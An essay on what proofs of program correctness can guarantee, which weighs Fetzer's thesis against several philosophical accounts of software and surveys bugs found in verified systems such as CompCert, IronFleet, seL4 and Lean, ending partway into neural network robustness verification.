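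Timothy Colburn, who co-edited the 1993 anthology with Fetzer, distinguished software from hardware but called software a "concrete abstraction". It has a medium of description, the language used to express an algorithm, and a medium of execution, the circuits. Software is concrete because it always has some physical form, and abstract because programmers write it without thinking about a particular machine. Irmak objects that if "concrete" means being in space and time and "abstract" means not being in them, software would have contradictory properties. The objection succeeds if the phrase is taken literally. Colburn's two media are still a useful reminder that the proof covers the programmer's description, while the particle struck the machine executing it, but "software" then names two linked things.

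### Software that can cease to exist

Irmak's own answer starts from how people ordinarily talk. Turning off a computer ends a run of Windows 7 but doesn't destroy Windows 7, so software is not a run. Breaking a disc destroys one copy of a program but not the program, so software is not a copy. The web browser Firefox 3 was one piece of software with different source texts for Windows and the Mac, so software is not a text either.

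The algorithm is a stronger candidate, but Irmak argues against it. Updates change the algorithm of Windows 7 almost daily, yet people still say they have the same software. Two programmers might independently write the same algorithm at the same moment, one for a large company and one as a student, and only the company's would become an expensive product that millions install. Irmak also cites a 1990 American ruling that one spreadsheet program infringed another's copyright by imitating its user interface. The court evidently thought there was more to the program than its text and algorithm.

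Irmak found a better comparison in music. A symphony is distinct from its performances and the copies of its score, and it did not exist before its composer wrote it. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson proposed that a musical work is a structure of sounds as a particular composer picked it out at a particular time. Irmak thought this nearly right, but such a structure cannot change, and programmers revise software constantly. Irmak therefore calls software an abstract artifact, something that has no location in space but that people create and that can cease to exist. This happens when its authors are gone, nobody will ever run it again, and no copies or memories of it remain. Irmak's example is Nim, a game that the British company Ferranti built a special computer to play in 1951. If Nim vanished completely and somebody later came up with the same algorithm, they would have created a new program.

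In *Software as a Social Artifact*, Wang, Guarino and colleagues (2014) also think it unhelpful to treat software as just code. They note that Microsoft Word had recently turned 30, and that its requirements, code and documentation had all kept changing.

On Irmak's view the particle did no harm to the sorting software, since only one run went wrong. But suppose that version 1.0 of the routine lacked its third line, so that it turned 3, 2 and 1 into 2, 1 and 3. Version 1.0.1 adds the line. If the two are the same software, it was incorrect and later became correct, and the proof holds only for the later version. So nobody can prove a piece of software, in Irmak's sense, correct for its whole life, even if no machine ever fails. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues made a similar complaint about changing programs. Irmak's account explains why the complaint is fair, because the software that customers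 buy and name lasts through the changes, while a proof covers only one version of it.

### What makes 1, 2, 7 a malfunction

A technical artifact is something that people make for a practical purpose. The structure of a screwdriver, for example, is a metal blade and a handle, and its purpose is to turn screws. Turner treats programs as technical artifacts and argues that a specification connects a program's purpose with its structure. He writes that "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact".

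The point of "jurisdiction" becomes clear when the two disagree. Turner contrasts a specification with a model: people revise a model that doesn't match the thing it describes, but they repair a thing that doesn't match its specification. The same program text can be used as either. A physicist who used the sorting routine to describe how this computer behaves would have to admit after the bad run that the description was false. A programmer who used it to prescribe what the computer should do would keep the routine and might replace the memory.

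According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Duncan concludes from this that a program is itself a specification for the machine that runs it. This matters when the customer's specification is weak. If the customer had required only ascending order, the output 1, 2, 7 would have met the requirement, but the computer would still have malfunctioned, because it turned a 3 into a 7, which the routine does not prescribe.

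This result does not follow from what devices do alone. If a thing's purpose were simply whatever it can do, a phone app for blocking call centres that began to block its owner's friends would have acquired a new purpose instead of becoming faulty. Likewise, a computer that turned 3 into 7 would just be computing something else. Turner also holds that intentions alone are not enough, because some structure has to carry them out.

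Alan Turing had already separated two kinds of error in 1950. In an error of functioning, faulty equipment does not carry out its instructions. In an error of conclusion, the machine carries them out and still does not do what people wanted. In 2013 Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero expanded this into a classification that places errors at every level from the customer's intention to the circuits. The sorting routine could suffer from these:

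| What goes wrong | Kind of error | How people could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification requires ascending order and also requires every number to stay where it is | Conceptual: the requirements conflict | A proof that no program can meet them for 3, 1, 2 |
| The customer wanted the largest number first | Material, in the specification | Asking the customer |
| The third line is missing | Material, in the program | An attempted proof, or a test with 3, 2, 1 |
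| A particle changes a bit | Performable: a physical fault | Running the program, or circuits that check the memory |

With Luciano Floridi, they added that a type of software can be badly designed, but it cannot break down the way a single memory chip does when it stops working like other chips of its type. If the routine is missing its third line, every copy gives the same wrong answer.

Turner's account comes closest to what programmers do, and it also gives a proof a clear subject. The proof about the sorting routine establishes what any computer running it ought to produce from 3, 1 and 2. That conclusion holds even if a particle disrupts a computer and changes its output, so the proof leaves open whether a given computer will produce the correct result.

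Egdaylight similarly classes laptops as physical objects, programs and programming languages as technical artefacts, and Turing machines (the simple mathematical computers that Turing defined in 1936) as abstract objects.

### Programs, processes and models of processes

Smith used the moon alarm and the refrigerator in notes for a course on 3-Lisp, a programming language he had designed, a year before he published his paper on the limits of correctness. The notes, *Lecture Notes #13 Semantics, Mind, and Failure* (1984), distinguish a program, which is a piece of language, from a process, which is what happens when a computer runs the program. A process depends on the computer's transistors, and if one breaks, the process is likely to be at least slightly affected. A model of the process doesn't depend on the transistors. It may become false when one breaks, but it still exists, just as a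 model of a road still exists after rain washes the road away.

In the sorting example, the listing is the program, the run is the process, and the middle column of the table above is a model of the process. The particle altered the run but not the model, so the model was no longer true of that run.

The notes describe a proof of correctness as showing that the process a program brings about will satisfy the specification. By their own distinction between models and things, this is too strong, since no rule of the language excludes a stray particle disturbing the process. The proof shows only that the model of the process satisfies the specification. The notes discuss that distinction at length, yet the mistake appears a few lines before a warning that a program proved correct can fail in many ways. Barwise later called this confusion of a model with the thing it represents the Fallacy of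 Identification.

Fetzer returned to the subject in 1999, starting from Smith's paper. He described a specification as a model of a problem and a program as a model of a possible solution. He thought programming languages were models too. High-level languages, such as the one the sorting routine is written in, model abstract machines, while low-level languages, which are close to the machine's own instructions, model physical ones. Programming therefore depends on models embedded in other models.

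This is easier to reconcile with verification than his 1988 use of the word "program". A proof about the sorting routine now concerns an abstract machine, and evidence from experience is needed lower down, to show that the chip carries out the machine's instructions. Computational Logic's proofs fit this view well because each related one model to another.

Turner's distinction between prescribing and describing raises a difficulty for Fetzer's account of low-level languages. If those languages were models in Turner's sense, the bad run would be a reason to revise the language. Nobody would do that, because chip engineers treat the machine's instructions as a specification that the chip must meet. But Fetzer can fairly reply that someone deciding whether to rely on the computer wants to know what it will do. For that person the instructions have to serve as a description, and the bad run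 counts against that description.

### Hähnle's refutation

Hähnle's attempt to refute Fetzer depends on distinguishing a program, which is the mathematical object, from code, which the machine executes. Under those definitions, the proof above does verify the sorting routine. But Fetzer also accepted such proofs and called their subject an algorithm, so the two men disagree about what the word "program" means.

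Hähnle's second claim is that separating program from code is not enough, because a program has no definite meaning until somebody decides what its meaning should cover. Suppose the sorting routine ended with an instruction to print the result. In Java such an instruction always runs, and the program can find out only afterwards whether the printing worked. An exact specification would have to describe the printer, but the programmer may not know which printer there is, or whether there is one. People therefore choose what to include based on what the program is for. Without this application context, Hähnle writes, a program "segues into code and Fetzer's criticism applies".

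So his refutation applies to a program together with a decision about what to ignore. One could include faulty memory by defining an abstract machine in which any single number may change at any moment. The sorting routine is incorrect on that machine. A more careful routine could store each number three times and take the majority. If at most one copy changes, the other two still agree on the right number. This is a mathematical proof about physical faults, but only measurements of real memory can support its premise that at most one copy changes.

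Hähnle also thinks that some companies profit from the confusion. He quotes Apple's slogan for the Mac operating system, "Security. Built right in.", as typical of advertising that implies the code on the customer's computer is secure, when people have analysed only some aspects of some of the programs. Cohn made much the same complaint about the advertisements for VIPER.

### When does a device run a program?

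A proof about a program helps a computer's owner only if the computer runs that program. The simplest theory of what it means to run a program is the mapping account. On this account, a device runs a program if we can match each physical state of the device with a state of the abstract machine, so that whenever the device moves from one state to another, the abstract machine moves between the matching states. Refinement proofs such as Cohn's and Hunt's establish this kind of match between two descriptions, whereas the mapping account requires one between a description and a physical object.

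The match depends on how people label the physical states. Take a gate whose output wire has a high voltage only when both of its input wires do:

| Input wires | Output wire | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

With the first labelling the gate computes AND, and with the second it computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Nothing in the gate itself makes either labelling the correct one.

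In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object realises every abstract machine with a finite number of states, if any labelling of the object's physical states is allowed. John Searle argued similarly in 1990 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He concluded that something is a computer only because an observer assigns it that role.

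A stone warming in the sun will serve for the sorting routine:

| Temperature of the stone | What we let it stand for |
|---|---|
| 20.0 degrees | 3, 1, 2 at the start |
| 20.1 degrees | 1, 3, 2 after the first line |
| 20.2 degrees | 1, 2, 3 after the second line |
| 20.3 degrees | 1, 2, 3 after the third line |

Every change in the stone matches a step of the routine, so by the mapping account the stone has sorted the numbers. We can relabel the bad run in the same way. If the memory contents 1, 7, 2 stand for 1, 3, 2, and 1, 2, 7 stand for 1, 2, 3, then the computer made no mistake. If people may choose labels this freely, no device can malfunction. A proof about a program would then hold for every device, and Fetzer's thesis would be trivially false.

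Patrick Hayes, an AI researcher, replied to Searle that calling something a computer would be uninformative if everything were one. He proposed that something is a computer only if the patterns stored in it can change themselves, like writing that alters itself on a sheet of magic paper. This excludes the stone, but it doesn't settle which program a real computer is running.

In 1996 David Chalmers and Jack Copeland each gave a stronger reply, which requires the mapping to cover what the device would have done in other circumstances as well as what it did. Had the numbers been 2, 3 and 1, the routine would have taken a different course, but the stone would have warmed in the same way. The requirement also rules out the relabelled memory. In a run without any fault that starts with 7, 1 and 2, the memory holds 1, 7, 2 after the first line, just as it did in the bad run after the particle struck.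 The same contents would have to stand for 1, 7, 2 in one run and for 1, 3, 2 in the other. No single labelling makes both runs correct, so the bad run again counts as a failure.

Applied strictly, their account implies that no real computer runs any program, because every real computer would depart from its program in some circumstances, for example when a particle strikes it. It also implies that a faulty run isn't a run at all, which is the mistake that Suber warned against. Turner's account avoids this, because a device can still be judged against its specification when it fails to match it. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, in a 2024 book, relax the requirement in another way. They ask for a mapping that survives small disturbances and whose physical states reliably carry the same information. A passing cloud would disrupt the labelling of the stone, whereas a computer tolerates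 small variations in its voltages.

All these replies are meant to defend the ordinary idea of a computer, but they also support Fetzer. If the mapping must hold for untried inputs and through disturbances that haven't happened yet, then the statement that this computer runs this program is a prediction about a physical object, and it needs evidence from experience. Turner's account adds a human decision about what the device is for, which a proof can't supply either.

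### Which answers make Fetzer right

Fetzer's thesis was that no mathematical proof can guarantee, without premises drawn from experience, that a program will perform correctly. Its truth varies with the meaning of "program":

| What "program" names | What is incorrect in the bad run | What a proof can be about | Fetzer's thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listing with the rules of its language, the function, or Hähnle's "program" | Nothing in the program | The program | False |
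| The run, or Hähnle's "code" | The run | A model of the run | True, but equally true of toasters |
| Suber's pattern | Nothing, until someone brings in a purpose | The pattern, read in a chosen language | False, and trivially so if any reading will do |
| Moor's or Colburn's two-sided program | The physical events | The instructions | False of one side, true of the other |
| Irmak's abstract artifact | One run, but not the software | One version | False of a version; true of the software's whole life even without hardware faults |
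| Turner's technical artifact | The machine, judged by the program | What the machine ought to do | False about what it ought to do, true about what it will do |

Fetzer used "program" to mean the run, or at least something a machine can run, and in that sense he was right. But his thesis is then an instance of a general truth about all physical things, not just computers. It is worth stating only because the word "program" makes it easy to move from the listing to the run without noticing, as happened in the advertising for VIPER and the notes for the 3-Lisp course. The move is easiest to spot in Turner's account, because going from what a machine ought to do to what it will do plainly requires another premise.

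## What has gone wrong in systems that were proved correct?

People can use a proof to predict what a computer will do only if the computer matches the description in the proof. One of the best-known proofs in programming described the computer incorrectly, and nobody pointed this out for two decades.

### Binary search

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining part and discarding the half that cannot contain the item. Jon Bentley, who taught at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote about it in a column called "Writing Correct Programs" in the December 1983 Communications of the ACM, and again in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986). He proved his version correct and then tested it. Joshua Bloch, an engineer at Google, reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that Bentley's version contained a bug. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard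 library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

The program uses two positions, low and high, to mark the ends of the part of the list still to be searched. Each pass computes the middle as (low + high) / 2, rounded down. Java's 32-bit integers, as in Hähnle's example, stop at 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum loses 4,294,967,296 and becomes negative. In a list of 1.5 billion items, a search for one near the end makes low + high exceed that limit.

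| Pass | low | high | low + high | Middle, in ordinary arithmetic | Middle, in Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,499,999,999 | 1,499,999,999 | 749,999,999 | 749,999,999 |
| 2 | 750,000,000 | 1,499,999,999 | 2,249,999,999 | 1,124,999,999 | −1,022,483,648 |

In the second pass Java stores the sum as −2,044,967,297, halves it, and looks for an item at a position that does not exist. A Java program then stops with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable. Bloch's first repair is to compute low + (high − low) / 2. Here the difference is 749,999,999, half of it is 374,999,999, and adding low gives the correct middle. He also offered a repair for C, but corrected it two years later because it still used an addition that the C standard leaves undefined when the sum is too large.

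According to *A Survey of Binary Search*, programmers have argued about whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. The algorithm is correct for ordinary whole numbers, so the false assumption was about the machine. The original program is correct in Java under the precondition that the list has at most 1,073,741,824 items (2³⁰). In 1969 Hoare had asked programmers to state such conditions, but a list that long was inconceivable when Bentley wrote.

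Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. But Bentley had tested his version, and the Java version was used for nine years, a far larger test, before the error was reported. A proof that modelled 32-bit numbers would have failed at the line that computes the middle position, however short the lists people used. The case is therefore stronger evidence against proofs that model the machine wrongly than against proof in general.

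### Random programs against eleven compilers

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of verified and ordinary software is a test of C compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. The C standard lists 191 situations in which a program has no defined meaning and 52 in which the compiler may choose among several meanings. Csmith generated only programs whose output did not depend on either kind of situation, so when two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably the faulty one.

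"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of the widely used compiler GCC translated a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned true.

One of the eleven was CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program requires. Unlike the compiler in the Texas stack of 1989, it accepts most of a language that people use in industry. Csmith found faults here too:

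- **Six mistranslations.** They all came from the front end, the part that first reads the C program, which the proof did not cover. One made the statement "−1 is at most 1" false, as if −1 were a very large positive number.
- **Two illegal instructions.** CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert tried to fit −44,432 into 16 bits, which can go no lower than −32,768. The next tool in the chain, the assembler, rejected the instruction, so nobody got a wrong program.
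- **A handful of crashes.** A compiler that crashes produces no program, so these gave no wrong answers.

CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to the part of the front end where such mistakes had occurred. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith, after about six years of processor time, could not find a mistranslation. All the others had bugs in the middle part, which rewrites programs to make them run faster. CompCert's proof covers that part, and Yang and colleagues found no bugs there.

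This is strong evidence because the same tests ran on every compiler and Csmith was designed mainly to test the middle part. But Csmith did not generate programs with fractional numbers, text strings or functions that call themselves, and CompCert accepts only a subset of C, which leaves less room for error. Still, the difference was so clear in the part the proof covered that the proof probably deserves much of the credit.

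### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages and keep copies of the same data. It has to give right answers even when a message arrives twice or a computer crashes, and programmers find this very difficult. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

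| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data, so a crash in between lost both |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build script reported every program as verified |
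| The verified protocols | 0 | |

IronFleet's code did ignore repeated requests, so users would not have noticed the gap in the specification. To show that the gap mattered, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the code no longer ignored repeated requests, and the verifier accepted the result. A customer who sent "add one" once could then have raised the counter by two. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug, because they understood the property they had proved differently. They added a comment to the code to explain this. The other specification bug was in a small program that used Chapar, which contained a check that could never fail because the program reached it only when the condition was already true.

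Another mistake exposed the fault in the build script. IronFleet's developers had packaged the prover with incompatible libraries, so it crashed whenever it started. The script read the first message, which reported zero errors, and ignored the second, which reported the crash. As a result, it certified even programs that asserted something plainly false. Because of the third tool bug, a user who interrupted a check before it finished saw a report that the files had passed.

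All 11 bugs in the connecting code were in two of the prototypes. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had none of them. Unusually, one of the 11 occurred in code that the proof assistant had generated from a verified function. The function was logically correct, but it used up a region of memory called the stack and crashed when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover how much memory the function needs.

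For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in everyday use. They counted 555 bugs, including 12 in the protocols, with at least one protocol bug in each system. They declined to compare the totals because the everyday systems had many more features, users and programmers than the verified prototypes. Still, the 12 bugs show that skilled teams make mistakes in protocols, where the verified prototypes had none.

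They also explained why. One mistake is enough to cause a bug in unverified code, but a mistake in a verified component survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it. Their seven-line change to IronFleet introduced such a pair of mistakes, which they had to construct deliberately.

The same counts suggest that a verified protocol does little for the whole system, since only about 2 percent of the reported bugs were in protocols, while 70 percent were in storage and management tools. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to the system safety mailing list about the study, Jones (2017) argued that the fair question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Neither this study nor the one on compilers can answer that, because they didn't measure what the proofs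 cost or what other methods would have achieved for the same money.

### What seL4's proof leaves out

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, publish what their proof takes for granted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the compiled machine code as well, so on those processors users no longer have to trust the compiler. It still assumes that:

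- about 340 lines written directly in the processor's own instructions are right (the number is for ARM processors);
- about 1,200 lines that start the kernel leave it in the expected state;
- the hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it;
- the kernel manages the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories, correctly;
- other devices that can write to memory directly, such as some network cards, do not overwrite the kernel;
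- the hardware model includes every route by which secret information could leak.

seL4 comments on the last of these: "We know this not to be the case." The page also repeats the remark by Einstein that Fetzer used in 1988, and it accepts that a proof gives no absolute guarantee about the physical world. In a separate overview of the proofs, seL4 adds that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not cover. Thirty years earlier, people had accused verification researchers of hiding such limits. Here the researchers state them more exactly than Fetzer did, and they argue that a short list of specific assumptions is much easier to check than many thousands of lines of code.

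The assumption about leaks fails because one program's use of memory changes what the cache contains, and so how long another program has to wait for its own data. The second program can therefore learn something about the first without reading anything that belongs to it. Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, collected about 2,000 hours of measurements of such leaks on seL4. Defences that had worked very well on processors a few generations older were weaker on recent ones. In one case they reduced the leak to about a hundredth of its original size without closing it.

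The leaks did not contradict any theorem about seL4. The confidentiality theorem covers information that passes through what the kernel stores, and its model has no clock. *Time Protection*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, calls timing leaks the last fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems. Researchers want to extend the proof to cover timing leaks, but as of June 2026, Sison was still working on the obstacles (*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, 2026).

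This is Smith's gap between a model and the world. The designers of the radar station at Thule had not thought of the moon, but the seL4 researchers knew about timing, listed it as an exclusion, and then measured it. Users who read the list can decide whether timing matters for them, as it might if customers who do not trust one another share a machine.

### Bugs that AI tools found in 2026

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes a programmer's use of AI agents to attack lean-zip, a file-compression library with a proof in Lean. The library's central theorem is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The main result, quoted under the same title on jmason.ie (2026), was that the library's own code made no memory errors in 105 million test runs.

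The search found two bugs elsewhere. One allowed a malformed file to make the program fail, in a part that had no specification. The theorem covers only data that the library has compressed, so it does not apply to files that somebody else has damaged or altered. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A reader in the discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) complained that the title was odd, since the proven code had turned out to have no bugs. The reader was right about the title, but anyone who runs the program also relies on the runtime.

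More worrying faults appeared that summer in Lean's kernel, the small core program that all its proof checking depends on. On 22 July, Lean's release notes (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a contradiction. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to cheat, so the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was safe.

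The next bug was less limited. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Starting with 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. Lean accepted Kumar's proof because of an error in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

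Users of Lean can protect themselves by running a second, independently written checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that the second checker, Nanoda, accepted the false disproof too. Nanoda did not share the kernel's error, but according to Lean's notes on the repair (2026) it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two independent checkers are a good defence against honest mistakes, because an honest proof is very unlikely to run into a different bug in each, but a weaker one against a person or AI system searching for a proof that both will accept.

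In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug in Lean, outside the kernel, that made a few lines of nonsense look like a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Anthropic had announced a complete proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

### Where the failures were

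We can sort all these cases by where the reasoning failed to match the running system. The table omits CompCert's crashes because Yang and colleagues did not trace them to a specific place.

| Place | Failures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | IronFleet's repeated requests; the empty check in the Chapar client; lean-zip's handling of malformed files | 3 |
| Assumption about hardware or environment | Binary search on long lists; two PowerPC instructions in CompCert; Verdi's use of memory; timing leaks on seL4 | 5 |
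| Unverified surrounding code | Six mistranslations in CompCert's front end; ten bugs in Verdi and Chapar; the error in Lean's runtime | 17 |
| Proof tool | Three in IronFleet's tools; two in Lean's kernel; one in Nanoda; one elsewhere in Lean | 7 |

The numbers are not rates, because people searched much harder in some places than in others. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, did not study operating systems or hardware. How to classify a bug is also a matter of judgement. Fonseca and colleagues counted Verdi's use of memory among the 11 bugs in the connecting code, but the false assumption was about how much memory the machine provides.

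In none of these failures did a correctness theorem about a working program turn out to be false in its own model. The theorem about binary search is true of ordinary whole numbers, and the one about seL4's secrets is true of a machine without a clock. But proof checkers have certified false statements. The contradiction that Gopinathan extracted from Kumar's proof is certainly false. The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture is invalid, but nobody knows whether its conclusion is false. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a true conclusion, which Andrew Wiles had proved properly. Machine Logic adds that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4, and in many others. Fetzer treated the validity of a formal proof as secure and its premises about the machine as doubtful. The Lean bugs show that people can be wrong about validity too, although such mistakes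 are far rarer than errors in what surrounds the proof.

Fetzer's central claim fits the evidence well. In almost every row, somebody relied on a false premise that no proof covered. But the false premises were seldom the ones he stressed. No failure in the table came from a broken circuit or a flipped bit. Most came from ordinary software that connected the verified part to a disk, a network or a programmer's screen. More proof and testing can reduce the risk from such software. CompCert's developer proved more of the front end, and Fonseca and colleagues built tools to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

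Smith's claim that a model always leaves something out fits the long lists, the repeated requests and the timing leaks, and he was right that a proof gives little warning of what its author has not thought of. But the people who wrote the proofs knew about several of the omissions, and a few months of determined testing found most of the others. These omissions were more like the tractor that Smith saw caught at a traffic light than like the moon over Greenland.

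Fetzer's practical forecast has held up less well. He expected people who pursued verification to gain little and perhaps lose a great deal. In the studies of compilers, distributed systems and lean-zip, researchers found no bugs in the verified parts but many in comparable unverified parts. The build script that approved everything shows how verification could do harm by creating a false sense of security, but researchers caught that fault in a prototype.

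### Reliability without proof

Verification researchers had also made a forecast that failed. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect unreliable programs to severely limit the size of software, because professional programmers delivered between one and ten errors per thousand lines and any one of them could in principle wreck a whole system. This expectation had helped to justify research on proof, including his own.

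By the 1990s telephone exchanges ran without interruption on tens of millions of lines of code, which programmers updated thousands of times a year. Hoare also cited a count by Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who studied the VIPER dispute. Of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, only about ten were due to software errors, mostly in calculating radiation doses for cancer patients. Almost none of this software had been proved correct.

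Hoare gave several reasons. Managers had learned to have experienced colleagues review every stage of the work, especially the specification. Good teams treated a failed test as evidence of a fault in how they worked, not just in one program. Programmers also over-engineered, as builders do when they make a beam twice as strong as the calculation requires. Some telephone systems ran programs that checked the systems' records and reset any that looked suspicious, which raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

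Hoare's most original explanation concerned debugging. Fixing errors one at a time works, even when there are far too many to remove, because errors seem to come in two kinds. A few soon cause failures, and programmers quickly remove them. The rest rarely cause failures, because people use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways. In a mature system, Hoare wrote, a newly discovered error might not recur for five thousand years. If customers report a hundred such errors a year, the system must contain about half a million, and fixing every reported error for a thousand years would lower the error rate by only a fifth.

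The binary search bug was an error of the second kind. It was harmless until companies such as Google had a billion items to search.

Hoare still gave research on proof part of the credit. It had supplied the reasoning behind practices that programmers now took for granted, such as avoiding jumps from one part of a program to another and having the compiler check that each variable holds the right type of value. He recommended concentrating the direct use of proofs on places where errors can go undetected through years of testing, such as the rules for how parts of a system take turns and the way a system recovers after part of it fails. The 2017 study supports that advice. The verified protocols had no known bugs, while Verdi's unverified recovery code lost data.

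But Hoare's explanation depends on people using software in ordinary ways. Csmith found hundreds of bugs in mature compilers by generating programs that no person would write. Attackers also look for rare paths, and kirancodes.me argues that AI agents are making this search much easier, when most existing software was never built to withstand it. If so, many of the errors that Hoare thought it sensible to leave alone will start to cause harm. A proof covers rare inputs as fully as common ones, so it becomes more valuable when someone is searching for the rare ones. But they can also search the unverified code around the verified part, as happened with lean-zip.

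## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

A proof that covers rare inputs would be especially useful for neural networks, because rare inputs that make them fail are easy to find. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers by many multiplications and additions, using stored numbers called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples, such as labeled photographs. The trained network may label most new photographs correctly, yet change its answer after alterations too small for a person to see.

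The code that runs a network is short, and people could verify it like any other program. But the labels depend on the parameters, so a proof that the computer multiplies correctly would tell us little about them. Researchers therefore try to prove properties of the trained network as a whole, most often local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if it gives every input within ε of x the same class as x:

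```
for every x′:  if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε  then  class(x′) = class(x)
```

The distance is often the largest change to any single input number. For a photograph whose colour values run from 0 to 255, ε = 2/255 means each value may change by at most 2.

This definition does not require the network's answer to be correct. A network that labels a picture of a cat as a dog, and still does so after every small change to the picture, is locally robust at that picture. Researchers therefore also report how often a network's answer is both correct and provably stable.

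### A proof about two inputs

The following network takes two numbers as input and has two ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0.

```
u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
score = u − v
```

The class is A if the score is positive and B otherwise. For the input (2, 1), u is 3, v is 1 and the score is 2, so the class is A. To prove local robustness at this input, we can use interval bound propagation, which replaces each input value with the range it may take and works out a range for everything computed from it. The score is at least the lowest u minus the highest v.

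| Quantity | At (2, 1) | Range for ε = 0.4 | Range for ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| u | 3 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| v | 1 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0 to 2.2 |
| score | 2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.4 to 4.2 |

For ε = 0.4, the score is always at least 0.4, which proves that the network assigns class A to all of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

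For ε = 0.6 the range includes negative scores, so the method gives no answer, even though the property is true. The method combines the lowest u, which needs x₁ = 1.4, with the highest v, which needs x₁ = 2.6, and no input has both. We can finish the proof by splitting the range of x₁ at 2. In the lower half, u is at least 1.8 and v at most 1.6. In the upper half, u is at least 2.4 and v at most 2.2. The score is therefore at least 0.2 in both halves. Researchers call this technique branch and bound.

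The property is false for ε = 1.1. The input (2, −0.1) gives u = 1.9 and v = 2.1, so the score is −0.2 and the class is B.

A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, as the case of 0.6 shows. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, but the number of pieces may grow enormously with the number of ReLU units. No known method settles every case quickly.

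Another method takes less computation because it only limits how fast the score can change. In this network, if neither input changes by more than d, the score changes by at most 2d. The score at (2, 1) is 2, so changing each input by less than 1 cannot bring it down to 0. Certifiers for larger networks compute a similar limit, called a Lipschitz constant, which is usually an overestimate. They then need only one comparison for each rival class. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that researchers have applied this method to networks with billions of parameters.

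### How far the methods reach

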